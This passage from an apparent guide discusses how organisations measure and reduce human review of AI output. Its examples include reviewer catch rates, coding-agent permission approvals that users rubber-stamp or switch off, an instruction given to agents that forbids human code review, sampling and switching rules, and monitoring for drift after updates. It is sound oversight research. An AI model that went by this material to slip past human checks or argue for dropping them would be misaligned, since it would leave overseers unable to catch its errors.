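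Like capture-recapture, the method gives too favourable a result when both people find the same errors easy to catch. Suppose the drafts contain 100 errors, 50 plain and 50 subtle, and each reviewer catches 80% of the plain ones and 20% of the subtle ones.

| | Plain errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Corrected by the first reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
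| Found by the second expert | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by the second expert and corrected by the first reviewer | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The true catch rate is 50%, but the audit will show 68% (34 ÷ 50). If the second expert can see the first reviewer's edits, the apparent catch rate rises to 76% (50 ÷ 66), because the edits reveal all 50 corrected errors while the expert finds only 16 of the 50 that remain. A comparison of drafts with final reports, like the one at Radiology Partners, could have this second bias.

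Having several experts agree on the errors in each draft reduces the problem. Kottler lists comparison with a consensus of radiologists as the only monitoring method that can detect automation bias in people, but notes that it is expensive and used only intermittently.

### Editing and timing logs

Most software already records how long a reviewer had a document open and what he changed. These logs cover every document and need no expert time, but they can't give a catch rate. A doctor may leave a note open while he makes a phone call, and a draft that he didn't edit may have been correct.

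Logs are better at proving that a review did not happen. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read. If doctors sign 30% of such notes within ten seconds of opening them, and errors are as common in those notes as in the rest, the catch rate can't be much above 70%. (The organisation first has to make sure that they hadn't already read the draft in another window.)

Large differences between reviewers are also worth a closer look. In Taylor's pilot, doctors left about 15% of the notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that variation will come from the doctors' style or the kind of patients they see. A blind second review of a few notes from doctors at each end of the range would show whether those who edit least also miss the most errors.

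### Whether a sign-off box helps

The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors using the province's approved AI scribes did not have to confirm, through a sign-off feature, that they had checked the notes. The audit recommended that vendors add a control to make this sign-off mandatory. It cites no evidence that such a control leads doctors to catch more errors.

Requiring doctors to tick an approval box may not help them catch errors. The physicians in the study of draft messages had to decide to send each reply, which is already a form of approval, and they still missed two thirds of the errors. If the box appears on every note, doctors are also likely to start ticking it out of habit. It can keep a draft from entering the record before anyone has opened it, and it makes clear who is responsible, but it may do little more than shift the blame from the vendor to the doctor.

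There is better evidence for controls that make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. In experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people relied less on an AI system when they had to make their own decision first. A scribe could ask the doctor to enter the new drug and dose before it displays the draft, then highlight any difference. This takes longer than ticking a box, so it makes sense only for the few facts where an error could cause serious harm.

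An organisation can test whether the box helps by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' catch rates on planted errors. If reviewers without the box catch a third of the errors, each group would need about 135 planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to a half, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial of another remedy, a nudge intended to make physicians less likely to accept ChatGPT-5.1's errors. The trial randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six written cases alongside the model's recommendations.

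### When AI produces more than people can review

A catch rate measured on documents that people review doesn't apply to those that nobody reads. For the whole workload:

remaining error rate = system's error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate when reviewed)

The share of work that people review can fall quickly when AI raises output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

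The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the results were roughly these:

| | Before | After |
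|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes that no human had looked at rose ninefold. AI took over much of the reviewing, and by the end it reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

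This is not evidence that more faults got through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower or hidden damage, because neither measure counts faults that nobody has noticed yet. An approval without comments doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless either, since the change may have been fine. The company would have needed to plant faults or run a second review to find out whether reviewers were catching a smaller share of them.

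The pressure on reviewers extends beyond one company. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures reflect people's impressions, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined records from the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators",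 the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on human reviewers. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. Some organisations have abandoned human review altogether. The study quotes an instruction forbidding people to review code, which the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents.

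He and colleagues recommend that organisations plan reviewers' time as carefully as they plan output, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. Otherwise, overworked reviewers make that decision themselves each time they approve a change quickly. Suppose a doctor has an hour a day to check notes and needs three minutes for each, so she can check 20 properly. If the scribe lets her see enough patients to produce 30 notes, she has two minutes for each, and the catch rate that the hospital measured at 20 notes a day no longer applies.

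## When checking can be reduced and when it must be restored

Once an organisation knows how often its system errs and how many of those errors its reviewers catch, it will usually want to save time by checking less. But those figures apply to the system as it was during the test, so the organisation also needs to decide in advance what would make it increase checking again.

### Ways of checking less

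An organisation can reduce checking by having people read a sample of the outputs instead of all of them, using one reviewer instead of two, or having people read only the riskier cases. Suppose 3% of the clinics' 50,000 notes a year contain a critical error, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the notes she reads.

| Arrangement | Readings a year | Critical errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers read every note | 100,000 | 240 |
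| One reviewer reads every note | 50,000 | 600 |
| One reviewer reads the riskiest 30%, which contain 80% of the errors | 15,000 | 780 |
| One reviewer reads a random 10% | 5,000 | 1,410 |
| Nobody reads any | 0 | 1,500 |

Reading a random sample measures the error rate but corrects very few errors, as with the rescreened cervical smears. An organisation should therefore move to sampling only if it can accept the errors that go uncorrected.

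Dropping a second reviewer lets through the errors she would have caught after the first reviewer missed them. The table is based on the assumption that the two miss errors independently, in which case dropping her adds 360 errors a year. If she catches only 20% of the errors the first reviewer misses, the two together leave 480 a year, and dropping her adds 120.

Reading only the riskier notes seems the most efficient option in the table, but it depends on sorting the notes correctly by risk. The clinics could sort by facts that don't depend on the scribe's output, such as whether the doctor changed a prescription, or by the system's confidence score. Using the confidence score is riskier, because nobody will read notes that have high scores but contain errors.

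Sorting can also fail because staff misunderstand what the system covers. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital used AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The product was not approved for children, so it did not move up the scan of a child with bleeding in the skull. The radiographer had noticed the bleeding but assumed the AI would deal with it, and the report came several hours late. The hospital then kept the tool for adults and put every child's head scan at the top of the list.

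### The break-even rule

Checking an output is worth the cost as long as:

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of a check

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, an uncaught error does $500 of harm and a check costs $4, checking is justified when the error rate is above 1.33%. At an error rate of 2%, each check prevents $6 of harm on average (0.02 × 0.6 × $500), while at 1% it prevents only $3.

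The true error rate is unknown, so the organisation should use the upper end of its confidence interval. By the method behind the rule of three, about 224 consecutive outputs without an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.33%. Those checks have to be more careful than everyday review, which misses 40% of errors.

Under this rule, the case for dropping review gets stronger as reviewers get worse. If they catch only a third of errors, the break-even error rate rises to 2.4%. The arithmetic is correct, but the organisation should first find out whether it can raise the catch rate. A check that costs $5 and catches 90% of errors breaks even at an error rate of 1.1%.

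The rule also leaves out what the organisation learns from checking. If the organisation stops checking altogether, it no longer knows the error rate on which the decision depends, so it should keep checking a small sample even when the rule implies that checking is not worthwhile.

### When averages mislead

Suppose the clinics' overall rate of errors is 1% and the average harm is $500, so that checking every note loses money. The same averages could describe two quite different kinds of note:

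| | Notes | Error rate | Harm per error | Harm prevented per $4 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change of medication | 8,000 | 0.5% | $50 | $0.15 |
| Change of medication | 2,000 | 3% | $800 | $14.40 |
| All notes | 10,000 | 1% | $500 | $3.00 |

Checking all 10,000 notes costs $40,000 and prevents $30,000 of harm. Checking only the notes with a medication change costs $8,000 and prevents $28,800. If the clinics had relied on the averages, they would have stopped both kinds of check.

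Rare but grave errors are harder to deal with. An average harm of $500 could also mean that one error in 1,000 does $500,000 of harm and the rest do almost none. If an audit found 100 errors, there would be a 90% chance that none was grave (0.999¹⁰⁰). The clinics would then estimate the average harm at almost nothing and stop checking, even though the true average was high enough to matter. They may also be unwilling to treat one patient's death as equal to a thousand small corrections.

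Food inspectors have the same problem with cans whose seals have failed, which can cause fatal poisoning. Sampling guidelines on the site of FAO, the United Nations' food agency, give the example of a batch of 3,454 cans. Inspectors would have to test 2,165 of them, nearly two thirds, to have no more than a 0.1% chance of missing the problem when 0.2% of the cans are defective. The guidelines therefore favour a simple, non-destructive check on every can, such as looking at whether the ends curve inwards as they should. They also set much lower limits for safety defects than for quality defects, and a batch has to meet both.

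The clinics could copy this. Software could compare every drug, dose and allergy in every note with the patient's record and send any mismatch to a doctor, while people read only a sample of the remaining notes.

### Switching rules in industrial inspection

Factories that buy parts in a steady series of batches have long had formal rules for inspecting less when quality is good and more when it isn't. The best known are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard whose current edition dates from January 2026. It applies to more than physical parts, since the previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), also lists data, records and administrative procedures.

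Inspection has three levels, called normal, tightened and reduced, and begins at normal. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the conditions for moving between them:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | Switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails |
| Normal | Tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
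| Tightened | Inspection stops | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

The switching score measures how long quality has been good. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for business software that applies the 1999 edition, explains how inspectors calculate it. If the plan allows two or more defects in a sample, they add three points for each batch that would also have passed at the next stricter quality limit. If the plan allows one defect or none, they add two points for each batch that passes. Any other result resets the score to zero. To qualify for reduced inspection, a supplier needs 10 to 15 good batches in a row, steady production and the agreement of whoever is responsible for inspection. Reduced inspection ends after a single failure.

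An organisation could treat each week's AI output as a batch and apply the same logic, reducing checks only after months of good results and restoring them after one bad result. The switching rules in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) are meant to protect the buyer if quality gets worse and to reward consistently good quality with lower inspection costs. The standard applies to batches from one producer using one process. By that reasoning, a new version of an AI model is a new process, and its switching score should start from zero.

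The standard's sampling tables are less suited to checking AI systems than its switching rules. The tables use an acceptance quality limit, a defect rate at which most batches should pass, so they mainly protect a good supplier from rejection. In the IFS example, inspectors test 125 parts against a limit of 0.65% and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. A batch with about 4% defective parts would still pass one time in ten. A pass mark is meant to keep bad systems out, so the organisation should take only the switching rules from the standard and base its sample sizes on the acceptance plans described earlier.

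The 2026 edition also adds a route to skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip whole batches chosen at random. Reading a few outputs every week suits an AI system better, because a faulty update could go unnoticed for as long as inspectors were skipping batches.

### Automatic release of laboratory results

Medical laboratories have let software release routine blood results without a person looking at them for decades, a practice called autoverification. A typical set of rules releases a result only if all these conditions hold:

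- The analyser reported no fault, and the latest control samples, whose true values the laboratory knows, gave the right answers.
- The result lies within the range that the analyser can measure reliably and within limits that the laboratory has set for that test.
- The result isn't so abnormal that somebody has to telephone the doctor.
- The result doesn't differ too much from the patient's previous one, a comparison called a delta check.

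A member of staff checks any result that the rules do not release automatically. Laboratories test the rules on stored or invented results before relying on them and again after changing them. They also need a quick way to switch off automatic release.

Most of these conditions test something other than whether the result looks plausible. The control samples show that the machine is working that day, and the delta check can reveal that somebody swapped two patients' tubes. An organisation that wants to release AI output automatically can look for similar evidence, such as planted cases that the system must get right each morning, or a comparison with the patient's earlier scan.

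The comparison has limits. A blood analyser measures one quantity, and its faults often affect a whole run of samples, including the controls. An AI scribe can write 99 correct notes and then invent an allergy in the hundredth, and no control sample would reveal the error. Rules based on normal ranges are also poor at catching errors that look normal, such as "no known drug allergies" in the note of a patient who has one.

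### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence that AI can replace part of human reading comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI scores could be used to decide which mammograms needed only one reader. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram in the intervention group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

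The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), addresses how many cancers the screening missed, a question earlier studies left open. It counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is large-scale outcome tracing that doesn't depend on assessments by the radiologists or the AI.

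| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women randomised | About 53,000 | About 53,000 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Approximate number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading fell by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. False positives did not increase, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

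The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported reading is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Reading fell by 44% without noticeably more missed cancers, which is a good enough result. The trial did not establish the 12% cut in interval cancers that several news reports announced. The groups had 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to about 1.2. The true effect could be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more.

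The same caution applies to subgroups. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, which rests on even fewer cases. The 29% rise in detected cancers is much larger than the fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found in time, or that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman.

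The German PRAIM study was larger but provides weaker evidence about misses. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI and did so for 260,739 women. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. According to the European Medical Journal's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection in Real-World Study*, 17.9% of the women called back for more tests with AI support had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those called back without it, so the extra detections did not come from calling back more women.

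PRAIM didn't randomly assign women to the two groups, so differences between the women or in how radiologists used the software may explain part of the gain. Two radiologists still read every woman's images, as Inside Precision Medicine points out, so the study didn't test replacing one of them. It also had no results on interval cancers, which the researchers left to later follow-up, according to CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate*.

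MASAI therefore justifies moving from two readers to one for most women, provided that the screening programme uses similar software and keeps counting interval cancers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence about moving from one reader to none. It also tested only Transpara version 1.7.0.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays on its own. They would set the threshold for flagging a film so low that the AI clears only those it rates as clearly normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, has had European certification for such a product since 2022.

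In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark published a test of a commercial product on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Thoracic radiologists had classed 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal and 429 as normal.

| | Abnormal films | Normal films |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have reported as normal | 10 | 120 |
| AI would have passed to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 |

The AI's sensitivity was 99.1%, and it cleared only one of the 617 films with a critical abnormality. The radiologists had noted abnormalities in a much smaller share of the abnormal films in their original reports, though reports often leave out minor findings.

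The elusion rate is less impressive than the sensitivity. Of the 130 films that no radiologist would have read, ten (8%) were abnormal. One was critical, and with so few films the true share of critical ones could be as high as 4%. The hospitals would have had 8.5% fewer films to read. The trade-off would be better where most patients are healthy. If only 10% of films were abnormal and the AI performed the same, it would clear about a quarter of all films, and 0.4% of those would be abnormal.

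This is much weaker evidence than MASAI's. The hospitals tried the method only on past films, and the reference standard was radiologists' opinions of the films, not what later happened to the patients. The number of missed cancers can't be determined from the study, because a film counted as normal if it had a cancer the thoracic radiologists couldn't see. A hospital that wanted to try AI-only reporting could start with a silent trial and follow the patients the AI cleared through cancer registries for a year or two before letting any film go unread by a radiologist.

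### How users of coding agents change their habits

People who use AI agents to write software decide every day how closely to supervise them, and vendors record those decisions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asks the user's permission before it runs a command, unless the user has told it not to.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users' oversight of its agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users who let the agent work alone but step in when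 something looks unusual.

This looks like a move from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, which may be a sensible use of limited attention, but the figures don't show that it works. An agent that runs without stopping does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt, and nobody counted the harmful actions that users let through. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

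More recent figures suggest that many users have stopped reading the permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

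Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't in itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in which each met one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make human approval look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they would lose nothing if a file was destroyed. A developer whose own work was at risk would probably refuse more often. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers being compared were in the same artificial conditions, and it fits what experiments on automation bias have found.

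### Whether to keep reviewing everything

Having a person review every output is most justified when an error would be grave and irreversible, because a later audit could not undo it. Universal review also protects against faults that nobody has thought to test for, including those that begin soon after an audit. It keeps reviewers in practice, which matters if the organisation has to do without the system. It also makes a named person responsible for each output, which patients and courts may reasonably expect.

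One argument against universal review is that if doctors miss two thirds of the errors in drafts, it leaves most of the harm in place and uses up hours that could have gone to the few cases where an error would matter most. Worse, managers may treat the signature on each document as proof that somebody checked it, and approve a system they would otherwise have rejected for its error rate. Every needless request also makes the next one easier to approve without reading, as the behaviour of Anthropic's testers seems to show.

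Much of the disagreement is about how many errors only the human reviewer would catch. Anthropic's experiment provides a rare figure for this. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so adding human approval would have raised the number stopped to 943. If that held in ordinary work, having a person approve each command would add almost no protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

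An organisation that keeps universal review because the stakes are high should have to show, by planting errors in the outputs, that its reviewers catch a useful share of them. If they don't, the review reassures people without protecting them much, and it would be better to review a fifth of the outputs properly than all of them badly. A vendor that says "a human reviews every output" should also be asked what share of errors those reviewers catch.

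### What the law and professional guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known legal limits on removing human oversight. Its duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that select job applicants, had not yet taken effect in late 2026. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor performance, and keep logs for at least six months.

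The Act does not generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such software before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. For other systems, sampling can satisfy the Act if someone with the authority and ability to intervene looks at the results. European data protection law is stricter in one respect, because it gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious effects made entirely by software.

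A product's approval can also limit how far checking can be reduced. If regulators approved an AI product to assist radiologists, a hospital that uses it to report scans without a radiologist is using it outside its intended purpose and takes on much of the responsibility for what goes wrong.

In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists lets each department set the frequency and size of its audits in proportion to the risk. It accepts lighter monitoring for low-risk uses, so that checking doesn't cancel out the time the AI saves. It also states that it does not intend its example of the child's head scan as acceptance of delaying or prioritising reports based on AI output alone. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep a register of the software that helps them interpret X-rays and similar images, including the version in use and the year they installed it.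 Departments need this record to match a change in performance with a software update.

### A permanent random sample

No matter how good the results are, the organisation should keep reading a small random sample of all cases, including those with the highest-confidence outputs. If experts read only low-confidence outputs, they will not find any errors in the high-confidence ones.

A control chart helps to separate a real change from ordinary variation. The organisation plots each month's error rate, or another rate it tracks, and investigates when a point falls outside these limits:

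usual rate ± 3 × √(usual rate × (1 − usual rate) ÷ number of cases)

In the Royal College's example, disagreement over pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8%, and the College suggests that the department watch all pneumothorax results more closely until it understands the cause. A rise to 8% is a clear warning in an audit of 400 cases, where the upper limit for chance variation is 5.6%, but it could still be chance in an audit of 100 cases, where the limit is 8.1%.

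A monthly chart is slow to show a rise in rare errors. Suppose the clinics read 300 notes a month and usually find critical errors in 0.5% of them. The chart's upper limit is then 1.7%, or just over five notes. If the true rate quadruples to 2%, each month's sample has slightly more than an even chance of crossing the limit. Meanwhile, about 80 notes with critical errors enter the records every month.

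A running score is quicker because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. The clinics can adapt the score from Wald's test into what statisticians call a CUSUM chart. They multiply the score by 4 after each error (2% ÷ 0.5%) and by about 0.985 after each correct note (98% ÷ 99.5%), but never let it fall below 1. The score rises quickly when several errors occur close together and hardly moves when they are spread over many months. The clinics investigate when it passes a limit chosen in advance, which determines how often they get a false alarm.

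Signals that take less work to collect, such as the share of cases the system flags, are good at revealing a burst of false alarms but poor at revealing misses. In the first worked example, where 1% of cases are positive, the system flags 585 of every 10,000. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would miss four times as many patients, but the number of flags would fall only to 555, well within ordinary variation. Running a set of known positives through the system every month would reveal the drop in sensitivity at once.

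### Updates to scanners and software

Performance can also change suddenly. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where the manufacturer upgraded the mammography machine's software. The upgrade altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the share of women the AI would have recalled tripled to nearly half, although the AI had not changed. After the site set a new threshold for the upgraded machine, the recall rate returned to an acceptable level and sensitivity remained high.

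That failure was easy to detect. If the usual recall rate was about 16%, a control chart with 100 women a day would have an upper limit of 27%, and a rate near 50% would exceed it on the first day. An upgrade that made the AI recall too few women would have been much harder to notice, since fewer recalls look like an improvement until the missed cancers appear.

In the College's second example, a hospital updated an AI tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans, and staff noticed that the results looked different. They compared both versions on the same scans. The number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, and the old one may have been worse. But if a patient's nodule seems to have grown between a scan before the update and one after it, the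 cause may be a growing tumour or only the change in software.

An organisation can find both problems before patients are affected if it keeps a set of past cases with a sound reference standard and runs them through every new version first. The College notes that a department looking only for a change doesn't have to settle the truth of every case, as long as it uses the same method each time. For this first comparison, experts therefore need to judge only the cases on which the two versions differ. But the organisation needs error rates to approve the new version for reduced checking, so it also has to test a sample of the cases on which they agree.

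When software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. The contract should therefore require notice of every change and, if possible, let the organisation stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

The organisation should write its triggers down before it relaxes anything, for example:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the AI, or of the scanner or software that feeds it | Rerun the stored cases and check every output until the new version passes |
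| A rate outside its control limits | Re-examine the cases concerned and check every output of that kind until the cause is known |
| A new site, supplier or group of patients | Treat the system as untested for those cases |
| One error that caused, or nearly caused, serious harm | Stop automatic release for similar cases and search past outputs for the same fault |
| A sharp fall in staff corrections | Plant errors to find out whether the system has improved or reviewers have stopped looking |

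Restoring full checking also takes staff time. At three minutes a note, reading all of the clinics' 50,000 notes takes 2,500 hours a year, or about 48 hours a week. If the clinics have given those hours to other work, they can't get them back the day an alarm goes off, so they need a fallback that doesn't require them, such as doctors writing their own notes until the fault is fixed.

### Labels that the system has influenced

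Once staff can see the system's output, audits against their decisions can increasingly overstate its accuracy. Suppose the AI finds 80 of 100 tumours, and radiologists working alone would find 90. After a year of relying on the AI, the radiologists look less carefully at unmarked scans and report the AI's 80 and only two others. An audit against their reports will put the AI's sensitivity at 98% (80 ÷ 82), when it is still 80%. The organisation may take this apparent improvement as a reason to check even less.

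The damage grows if the vendor uses the same reports to retrain the model. The 18 tumours that nobody reported become examples of healthy tissue, and the new version learns to ignore others like them. False alarms that staff accepted become examples of disease. Reducing the checks makes this worse, because if people correct only the low-confidence outputs, every high-confidence output enters the training data as correct.

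An organisation can limit the problem by recording whether the person who supplied each label had already seen the AI's output, and by having experts read the permanent random sample before they see that output. It should also keep the sampled cases out of any training data it sends to the vendor, because a model trained on them will do better on them than on new patients.
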